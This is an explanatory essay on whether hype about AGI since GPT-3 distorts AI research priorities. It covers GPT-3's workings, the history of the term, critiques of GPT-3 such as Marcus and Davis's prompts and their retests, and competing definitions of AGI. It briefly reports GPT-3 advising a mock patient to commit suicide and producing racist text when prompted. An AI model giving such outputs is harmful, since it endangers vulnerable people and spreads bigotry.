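# Whether AGI talk and hype since GPT-3 distort priorities in AI research and public debate

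## GPT-3, artificial general intelligence and the complaint about hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, though exact definitions conflict. For years, interest in AGI came mainly from a small research community on the edge of the field, but by the mid-2020s the heads of several of the largest AI companies were publicly promising it. Part of that change followed GPT-3, a text-generating system that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020.

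GPT-3 drew admiration, some of it breathless, but also a complaint that has grown with the industry. Critics say that talk of AGI overstates what such systems can do, and that the enthusiasm diverts money, research effort and public attention from better uses.

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to each token that could follow. If it gave the token that really came next a probability *p*, the error on that token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and large when *p* is close to zero. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. GPT-3's training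 covered 300 billion tokens. To write, the finished network predicts one token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

GPT-3 kept nearly the whole design of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of the year before, but had 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The largest comparable model until then had 17 billion. About 60 per cent of the training mix came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest from other web text, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. In the summer of 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote in Zimmermann's *Philosophers On GPT-3*, an online symposium, that "GPT-3 contains no major new technology", but still ranked it among the most important AI systems anyone had built.

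The novelty lay in how people could use it. Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable would normally fine-tune it: collect thousands of labelled reviews, or hundreds of thousands, train the network further on them, and start over for the next task. With GPT-3 the user could write the task into the prompt, the passage that the model continues. A prompt might look like this:

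```
Give the opposite of each word.
hot → cold
early → late
generous →
```

The most probable next word after a passage like that is something like "stingy", so a model that only continues text still performs the task. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. Brown and colleagues sorted prompts by the number of worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. GPT-2 could already do some of this, but badly.

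Examples also show the model what kind of answer the user wants. In one test, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage. An ordinary language model cannot tell that the passage ends there, so it gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Providing several sample passages, each with a blank and a one-word answer, removed the ambiguity and raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76 to 86 per cent. In the same symposium, Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam and in-context learning to walking into a series of exams after looking at the instructions and some sample questions.

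From the start, it was unclear whether "learning" was the right word for what GPT-3 did. The model might pick up a new task from the prompt, or it might recognise one that it had met in its training text. Brown and colleagues meant their terms to cover both possibilities. Askell tested GPT-3 on a made-up language, which it was very unlikely to have seen before, and got a sensible answer, but still doubted that anyone could easily tell learning from recognition. The distinction matters because learning a new task would show a rudimentary form of the flexibility that people associate with general intelligence, while recognising a familiar one would show an enormous stock of patterns.

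Size seemed to make the difference. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the bigger ones gained more from the examples in a prompt. Prediction error followed a power law, with each tenfold increase in training computation cutting it by about the same percentage. The scaling hypothesis is the broader view that larger models, more data and more computing power will by themselves yield much more general ability. Chalmers saw in GPT-3 "a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence", while guessing that human-level AGI was still decades away. The power law, however, forecasts only prediction error, not the point on the curve at which general intelligence would begin.

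MIT Technology Review's report *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* opens with a tweet from Arram Sabeti, a developer and early user: "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the hype had gone too far.

### From a fringe term to a company's mission

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers, but it did not spread from there. As Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, for MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling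 it?* (2025), that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking more of a field of study than of a thing to build.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said openly that a main aim was to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. Bruce Klein, a futurist who had been trying without success to raise the money, decided that investors would be easier to persuade once AGI had a higher profile. So in 2006 the two held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, largely at Klein's expense. There Goertzel discovered that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of damaging their reputations. A yearly conference began in 2008. Promotion and fund-raising went together from the beginning, but on too small a scale for anyone to complain of distorted priorities.

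AGI was slow to become respectable. Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". When OpenAI started in December 2015, as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, its founders did not use the term, and wrote of "human-level AI" in the announcement (OpenAI, 2015). In a new charter in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", if possible by building it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI".

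In March 2019 OpenAI set up a new legal structure to raise capital for its mission and announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, argued in *The OpenAI Mission* that deep learning, the family of neural-network methods used in GPT-3, had made steady progress in many areas since 2012, and that this made AGI worth taking seriously even though nobody could tell how far off it was. All of this happened more than a year before GPT-3, so whatever effect the excitement of 2020 had on priorities elsewhere, OpenAI had already committed itself to AGI and to very large computing bills.

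OpenAI has since used the term "AGI" more sparingly. It appears twelve times in the 2018 charter and twice in Altman (2026), *Our principles*, which replaced the charter as the company's statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the new document as a sign that OpenAI is less concerned with AGI than it was. That seems doubtful, since Altman restated the mission almost word for word and also wrote of "superintelligence".

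### The distortion argument in five premises

Critics rarely lay out their whole case in one place. Reconstructed from several of them, the distortion argument has five premises:

1. Companies, researchers and journalists claimed more for language models, and for the nearness of AGI, than the evidence supported.
2. AGI is a poor goal for AI research.
3. Nobody knows that language models lead to general intelligence.
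4. The claims moved research effort and public attention.
5. What they displaced was worth more than what took its place.

If all five hold, hype about AGI and language models has distorted priorities. Hype here means widespread overclaiming that raises expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supported.

Nearly all of this complaint appears in *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. The institute argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI firms sell themselves to investors, and that it excuses present harms. By its account, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed data centres' harm to the climate because AGI would have the best chance of solving climate change. The institute also overclaims when it writes that AI firms "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", since the chapter's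 references include a forecast of five to ten years from the head of Google DeepMind.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that such a vague and contested goal makes it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile aims. They would rather spread computing resources more evenly over many specific goals. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, co-author Margaret Mitchell gave assistive technology as an example of what loses out. Mitchell once worked at a company that made it, where the aim was to help people and AGI played no part. The example illustrates premise 5 but does little to support premise 4, because a field can lack attention for reasons other than AGI talk.

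Some of the premises can fail without much damage to the argument, but the conclusion needs both of the last two. If the claims about AGI did not change priorities, they were at most an embarrassment, and investors may have funded language models simply because customers wanted the products. If the displaced work was worth less than what replaced it, the change was an improvement. Calling the change a distortion or an improvement also requires a baseline allocation of effort, and people who choose different baselines can agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts.

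The first three premises give separate reasons to think the shift was a mistake. If AGI is a good goal, premise 2 fails, but effort could still be wasted if language models are the wrong way to reach it. If language models do lead to AGI, it may still be a bad goal, and the claims made in 2020 may still have gone beyond the evidence available then. Premise 5 would be much harder to defend in that case, however, because the displaced work would have to be worth more than real progress towards AGI. If the claims were accurate all along, there was no hype in the strict sense, but a similar complaint survives, because accurate claims can also draw people towards a poor goal.

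Premise 3 is cautiously worded as "nobody knows that", where some critics would write "they cannot". The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the stronger claim in 2020. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* reproduces a passage in which Vallor argued that understanding is a lifelong social labour and that, without it, GPT-3 fails to be intelligent, "as will its next, more powerful version". The cautious premise is much easier to defend and was plainly true of GPT-3 in 2020, but whether it is still true depends on what later models have done.

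The people in this dispute fall roughly into four camps. The first, which includes Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and the AI Now Institute, wants the field to stop using AGI as a guiding goal, however it might be reached. The second wants AGI but expects it to come from something other than language models. Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur, favours systems that work more like a human mind, according to TechTarget's *How far are we from artificial general intelligence?*, and Goertzel, who did much to spread the term, does not believe that language models will become human-level AGI. The third camp regards language models as real steps towards AGI, and includes the Microsoft team that in 2023 reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3. The fourth sees the larger danger in underclaiming, which means saying or implying that a system can do less than the evidence shows. Samuel Bowman's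 *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urges researchers to be cautious when they report the failures of language systems.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper; selected outsiders try the model that summer. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3, to the public. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Microsoft researchers publish "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". |
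| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. |
| January 2025 | At the White House, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank tells President Trump to expect AGI within his term, as Hendrix recounts. |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5. Enthusiasts who had hoped for a leap are disappointed and, according to MIT Technology Review, push back their forecasts for AGI. |
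| April 2026 | Altman publishes OpenAI's new principles. |

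## Whether claims about GPT-3 overstated what it could do

The first premise of the distortion argument is that claims about AI have been exaggerated, and GPT-3 is a good test case. Within a few months in 2020, OpenAI's researchers, early users, journalists and academic critics all published descriptions of the model, and its successors have since shown which criticisms still hold. The researchers were fairly careful, but many users and some journalists exaggerated what the model could do, and some critics exaggerated its limitations.

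### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Overclaiming means saying that a system can do more than the evidence shows. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, introduced the word "underclaiming" for the opposite fault. Bowman wrote that hype was real and did harm, but that researchers who tried to correct it often overcorrected.

One of Bowman's examples is SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a short passage. In 2017 two researchers, Jia and Liang, wrote a simple program that added text to the test that fooled many of the best systems of the day but not people. ReasoNet, the best system they examined, scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harsher of two altered versions. The finding deserved the attention it got, but people kept citing it as a fact about neural networks in general after newer models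 had done better.

| Version of the test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Milder altered version | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Harsher altered version | 39 | 64 | 69 |

The gap to a perfect score on the harsher version halved in two years, from 61 points to 31. An award-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

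Part of the trouble is that published criticism lags behind the models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, which came out in 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the published analysis was nearly three years. Anyone who surveyed the literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Performance could differ greatly between the two. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96 per cent.

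Bowman also objected to a popular way of making tests harder, in which people write questions while a model answers them, and researchers keep the ones it gets wrong. If the model makes any mistakes, researchers can collect enough of them to give it a score of zero, and similar models will also do badly. A careful person could score zero on a test made the same way, because people disagree about the answers to some questions and researchers could keep only those questions. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't measure ability. This matters for GPT-3 because the best-known evidence against it is a list of prompts that its critics chose for being difficult.

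### What OpenAI measured

Brown and colleagues tried GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing tests and several new ones. When the prompt included worked examples, its scores ranged from better than any earlier system to no better than guessing.

| Task | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 71% | 68% for an earlier system that could look up documents |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 65% | 57% for the average applicant |
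| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% | about 50% for the next-largest version |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80% | under 10% for the next-largest version |
| Adding four-digit numbers | about 25% | under 10% for the next-largest version |
| Reading questions from high-school English exams (RACE) | 47% | 90% for the best earlier system |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | 49% | 50% by guessing |

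GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell to about 10 per cent with five-digit numbers, so it plainly had no general method. But it had not simply memorised the sums either, since the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall. The researchers' verdict of "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic" was still generous, because the model got one in five three-digit additions wrong.

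The researchers tried several ways of phrasing the WiC question, and none helped. GPT-3 also did little better than guessing on much of ANLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman's warning applies to ANLI, because it consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, but not to WiC, which is an ordinary test. A much smaller model trained for WiC could do fairly well on it, while GPT-3 failed.

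Some of GPT-3's scores might have been too high because a bug had left test material in its training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so the researchers rescored each test using only questions that did not overlap with the training text. Most scores barely changed, but two fell by about three percentage points, and the researchers marked those with asterisks.

The news-writing experiment got more attention than any of this. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the headlines and subheadings of 25 stories from a news site, had it write articles of about 200 words, and asked about 80 Americans to distinguish these from the originals. Participants were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did no better with articles of about 500 words. When a deliberately bad model wrote the articles, people were right 86 per cent of the time.

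The participants judged whether an article sounded human, and an article can sound human and be entirely false. GPT-3 had only the headline and subheading to work from and made up the rest. In the article that people most often identified as machine-written, the presenter Megyn Kelly berates the actor Joaquin Phoenix on *The Tonight Show* about his dinner jacket. Only 61 per cent of the answers about it were correct. The experiment gave good evidence that GPT-3 wrote fluently and that easily produced false news was a danger, but no evidence that GPT-3 understood what it wrote.

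In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues listed many of the faults that critics would soon find. GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Brown and colleagues also expected that training larger models purely to predict text would probably run into limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images. This forecast suggests that the paper did not overclaim. It contains a few generous phrases, but the results that correct them are reported alongside.

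### What users and journalists made of it

Few people outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, so the public learned about it mainly from what those few chose to post. In July a developer, Sharif Shameem, posted a video of it turning plain-English descriptions of web pages into working code, and the video spread quickly. Such demonstrations were genuine, but they showed only that GPT-3 had done a task at least once, not how many attempts had failed, and people tend to post the attempt that worked. The overclaiming was mostly in concluding from one success that GPT-3 could do the task reliably, and viewers drew that conclusion on their own as often as the people posting drew it for them.

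The Guardian provided the best-known example in September, with an essay headlined *A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?* According to an editors' note below the essay, the newspaper supplied instructions and an opening passage, which Liam Porr, a student with access to GPT-3, ran to produce eight essays. The editors combined the best parts of each, cutting lines and paragraphs and reordering some of them. They added that this took less time than editing many human writers, and that they could have run one of the essays whole. That may be true, but readers could not check because the newspaper did not print the eight essays. Despite the honest note, the headline was dishonest, because people had picked and arranged the sentences, though GPT-3 had written them all. That selection removed the very faults that Brown and colleagues had reported, repetition and loss of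 thread.

Altman had tried to temper expectations in July. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he wrote on Twitter, adding that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. But in the same message he called GPT-3 an early glimpse of a technology that would change the world. Much of the excitement in 2020, including Chalmers's remark about a path to general intelligence, was also about GPT-3's successors, and tests of GPT-3 alone could neither confirm nor refute such claims.

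### Marcus and Davis's prompts

The most influential attack was *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review by Marcus and Ernest Davis, a New York University computer scientist who has worked for decades on common sense in machines. OpenAI had let journalists use GPT-3 but repeatedly put off Marcus and Davis, who called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay had access and ran their prompts for them.

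Each prompt was the start of a story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you drink it. GPT-3's continuation included the sentence: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway. In GPT-3's version, the host cuts the door in half with a table saw and removes the top half. This would not help, and nobody could do it with a table saw. In a third continuation, a lawyer with stained trousers wore a stylish bathing suit to court. When a prompt mentioned clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-3's answer was "I have a lot of clothes." In another story, a woman who had just heard that Jack already had a top said she would buy him a top. GPT-3 continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by describing the founding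 of the Cremation Association of North America.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". On their account, it wrote "You are now dead" because such phrases often follow stories in which somebody can't smell a drink and swallows it. This plausibly explains the mistake, but it may not explain everything GPT-3 did. The three-digit sums are hard to explain this way, because hardly any of them appeared in the training text.

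The article reports six failures and one success, which came when Marcus and Davis recast the grape-juice story as a multiple-choice question about safe and dangerous mixtures. They published their complete results as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, where the share of successes is higher. Of 157 tests, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

They also warned, rightly, that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that got a reasonable answer and kept no record of how many they dropped. The 45 per cent success rate therefore comes from prompts that a version of GPT-3 had already failed. Bowman would later object to this sort of test. GPT-3's success rate on everyday puzzles must have been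 higher, though nobody can say by how much.

The list also shows how much the results depended on chance. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, at different settings of "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. At the more random setting, GPT-3 sensibly had the host take the table apart. At zero, it gave the lemonade story a reasonable ending, in which the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. For both prompts, the article printed only the run that failed. The grading was also strict. One answer counted as a failure because a diner without a spoon asked a neighbour to share one, which Marcus and Davis thought nobody would do in a restaurant.

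Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which model failed, whether much better ones existed, and whether the tester had set out to trick it. Marcus and Davis did well on the first two points because they tested the newest model within three months of its announcement. They addressed the third point fully in their full list but said too little about it in the magazine. Their evidence was enough to show that GPT-3's answers were unreliable, since a handful of bizarre and unpredictable errors shows this however the tester found them. It was not enough to support the headline's claim that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

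### Floridi and Chiriatti's three tests

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti were even more dismissive. In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits and Consequences* (2020), they wrote that seeing the model as the beginning of general AI was "merely uninformed science fiction". They relied on three tests, covering mathematics, meaning and ethics. Blunt objected to all three in *Imitating Imitation* (2021).

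In the mathematical test, GPT-3 correctly solved *x* + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the solution of *x* + 40,000 = 100,000. OpenAI had already published how badly GPT-3 did with large numbers, so the test confirmed a known weakness. Blunt thought the test also left out something more interesting, that a program trained to continue text had learned three-digit arithmetic, which smaller versions could hardly do.

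Floridi and Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on meaning by asking how many feet fit in a shoe. It replied with a scene in which a man tells a boy that the answer is ten, and they judged the reply irrelevant. Blunt noticed that their prompt ended with a stray closing quotation mark. On the web, such a mark usually ends a line of speech in a story or news report, and GPT-3 had written lines that might come next. Floridi and Chiriatti did not report the temperature setting or how many times they had tried.

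The prompt for the ethical test, which again contained a stray quotation mark, was a request for GPT-3's opinion of black people. GPT-3 produced what reads like an interview with a man who makes racist remarks. Blunt agreed that GPT-3 could generate vile text, as other researchers had shown more systematically, and that this was a serious danger. But reporting a racist's opinions is not the same as expressing a racist opinion, so this example proved little.

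Blunt had no access to GPT-3 either, and could only show on the much weaker GPT-2 that the quotation mark tended to bring out dialogue. The objection is still a good one, because GPT-3 in 2020 continued documents, and a tester who expected it to answer questions could easily mistake a reasonable continuation for a stupid answer. Blunt also showed that right answers can mislead, since GPT-2 correctly answered "One" to the question about the shoe after a prompt with two absurd questions that had the same answer. A single reply, right or wrong, is therefore very weak evidence of what a model understands.

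### What became of the prompts

People had begun to rerun Marcus's examples before his article with Davis appeared. In January 2020 he had published a similar set of examples on which GPT-2 failed. A user of the forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 those examples inside a made-up conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers questions "clearly and correctly", and reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* that it handled all of them well. The framing made clear what kind of text GPT-3 should write, so this was a fairer test of what it could do than of what an ordinary user would get.

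In the best-known retest, described in *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed. He counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were marked. He then turned to the six prompts from the magazine article.

| Prompt | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | You take a sip to see whether it has spoiled the taste | 1 |
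| Table too wide for the doorway | Remove the table's legs | 1 |
| Lawyer with a bathing suit | Wears it, though this would not normally be appropriate | ½ |
| A top for Jack, who has one | Jack "will like a bottom" | 0 |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | They are at the dry cleaner's | 1 |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The ash makes it more bitter, so you pour it out | 1 |

The total was 4.5 out of 6. Alexander saw a pattern in which critics find a simple task that a model fails, say it needs true intelligence, and move on to another task once the next model can do the first.

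Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running nearly the whole original list on the newer version. They found 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers in 80 tests, so the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. With so few tests, chance alone could account for this difference. Some answers had become worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

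They also found a flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. A model whose answers varied at random, with an even chance of getting each prompt right, would get about half of its earlier failures right on a second attempt without having improved. Six prompts were far too few to rule out such chance gains.

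On the other hand, Davis and Marcus's percentages don't show an improvement that they described. The newer model was much less likely to say something ridiculous or wander off the subject, and its errors were subtler. Their strict marking treated small slips and complete nonsense alike, so it failed an answer about soup that was "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork". The two sides also marked nearly the same answer differently. Alexander gave half a point for the bathing suit answer, while Davis and Marcus failed their version because it added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather.

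Soon after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one enthusiast gave it all 15 of the prompts that Alexander had used and judged every answer correct. One of the prompts was the story about Jack's top, which goes back to a 1972 doctoral thesis. Marcus and Davis had described the story in 2020 as still beyond language technology.

### What the retests can prove

By 2023 the prompts were famous, and GPT-4's training text might have included them. Marcus had raised this possibility in 2022, pointing out that OpenAI kept its training data secret. The magazine article would have helped a model because it explained the right answers next to the wrong ones. People who changed the details of some prompts reported that GPT-4 still did well, but they tried only a couple. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for the 2022 results, because the newer GPT-3 should have scored much better than 50 per cent on the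 published list if OpenAI had trained it on that list.

Rewording is harder to settle because it bears on both what GPT-3 can do and how reliably it does it. When GPT-3 got the grape juice question right in a multiple-choice format, an optimist could conclude that it had the knowledge and had misread the task. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Both points are sound, since a model that succeeds with only some wordings has more ability than its worst answers suggest but is still unreliable. Blunt cites an example from Kevin Lacker, an early tester. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 answered three. But if the prompt included examples of nonsense questions with the reply that they made no sense, GPT-3 would often use that reply, and mostly in the right places.

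Marcus's reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, acknowledged that particular answers had improved but argued that the general problems remained and that new failures were easy to find. Davis found one on his first attempt, even after adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, a popular trick at the time. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died and asked when it would be alive again, and GPT-3's answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born. Davis collected more examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, describing them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".

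New failures show that a model is still unreliable, but they cannot show that it has stopped improving or lacks some essential ingredient, because a determined tester can find failures in any system that ever makes mistakes. Judging those claims requires knowing how often the model fails on questions that nobody chose for their difficulty, and how hard a tester has to work to find failures. Marcus accepted that any given prompt had become more likely to get a correct answer, but he still called the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "zero qualitative change", without specifying what test result would count as a qualitative change.

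Alexander was more careful than his admirers about what fixing such failures proved. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would greet users again if they typed "Hello" in the middle of a conversation. Alexander wrote that its makers could have fixed this without giving the program anything like human intelligence. Fixing the failures on Marcus's lists therefore did not prove him wrong about understanding, but it did show that those failures had not been good evidence of a permanent barrier.

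Alexander was the first in this exchange to compare GPT-3 with a person. He gave the prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent to GPT-3's 63, though one child is too small a sample to show much. Neither Marcus and Davis nor Floridi and Chiriatti reported how people did on their questions, and without that it is hard to say what GPT-3's failures mean.

### How the forecasts turned out

The popular claims overstated what GPT-3 could do in 2020. It was unreliable on facts, everyday physics and four-digit sums, which anyone who took the viral videos or the Guardian's headline at face value would not have expected. Marcus and Davis were right to warn people against relying on it. In a test by Nabla, a health-technology company, GPT-3 advised a mock patient to commit suicide.

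Critics were less accurate about the future. Brown and colleagues quoted an earlier group of researchers who had found that doubling the size of a language model added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. That group had concluded that making models larger "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the existing record of 68 per cent by eight points, even without examples in the prompt. Marcus had written in January 2020 that GPT-2's failures were a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Language models descended from GPT-3 now do skilled work in programming and mathematics, and a funder who had read his advice as a reason to abandon the method would have missed that progress.

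Critics can fairly answer that the method changed. OpenAI had also trained the version Alexander tested in 2022 to follow instructions, so it was not simply a larger GPT-3, and later systems added much more. Marcus's prediction was about models with "basically the same architecture but with more data". Brown and colleagues had also expected that training on text prediction alone would not be enough. The record since 2020 is therefore strong evidence against the view that language models were a dead end, but much weaker evidence against the view that size alone would not be enough.

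Few of the bets had a clear result. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement. GPT-4 did make elementary mistakes, such as miscounting the words in a sentence.

Alexander instead published forecasts with probabilities. He gave a 97 per cent chance that by 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was much better than those of 2022, and a 66 per cent chance that one would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example by beating a ten-year-old at such questions. Neither deadline has arrived, though the models of 2026 are clearly much better. He gave only a 40 per cent chance of reaching AGI with no further change of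 method beyond necessities such as sensors and longer inputs.

Alexander's bet with a reader called Vitor concluded sooner. Vitor thought that image generators could not combine the elements of a scene correctly without an internal model of the world, and that solving this might take something close to full AI. Alexander bet that it would be solved within three years. After three months he announced that he had won, which readers disputed. He announced it again in 2025, after a newer OpenAI system drew the required scenes. Marcus's best-known offer was to bet Elon Musk that AGI will not exist by the end of 2029. Musk never accepted, and the deadline is still three years away.

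## What AGI means and whether it is a useful research goal

Whether AGI will exist by 2029 depends on what counts as AGI. So does premise 2 of the distortion argument, that AGI is a poor goal for AI research. At least five definitions have serious backing. GPT-3 may already have met one of them, while the best models of late 2026 probably still fall short of another.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Work has a price, so this definition gives researchers at least something to measure. But the charter doesn't specify whether nursing and bricklaying count, and it names no test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, but set the threshold slightly lower, at human level or above.

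In private, OpenAI used another standard. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote press reports from December 2024 about an agreement with Microsoft, its main investor, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments were due to end once it reached AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests, and they may have settled on a profit figure because accountants can check it. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since the same model could pass the test as a monopoly product and fail it in a crowded market. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the companies rewrote the deal on 27 April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI builds.

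Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Morris, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels in 2023. They rated a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it covers. A general system at the lowest level, "emerging", does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "superhuman" is the top level. The team rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". Even specialists misread this rating. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, describes the same team as denying that current systems had reached any level of genuine AGI.

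François Chollet, a former Google engineer, has argued since 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that the skills it already has are poor evidence of it. He built a series of puzzle tests, called ARC, around this idea. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore and work out both the rules and the goal.

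Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they measure this with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Each of the ten abilities tested is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to qualify.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
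|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

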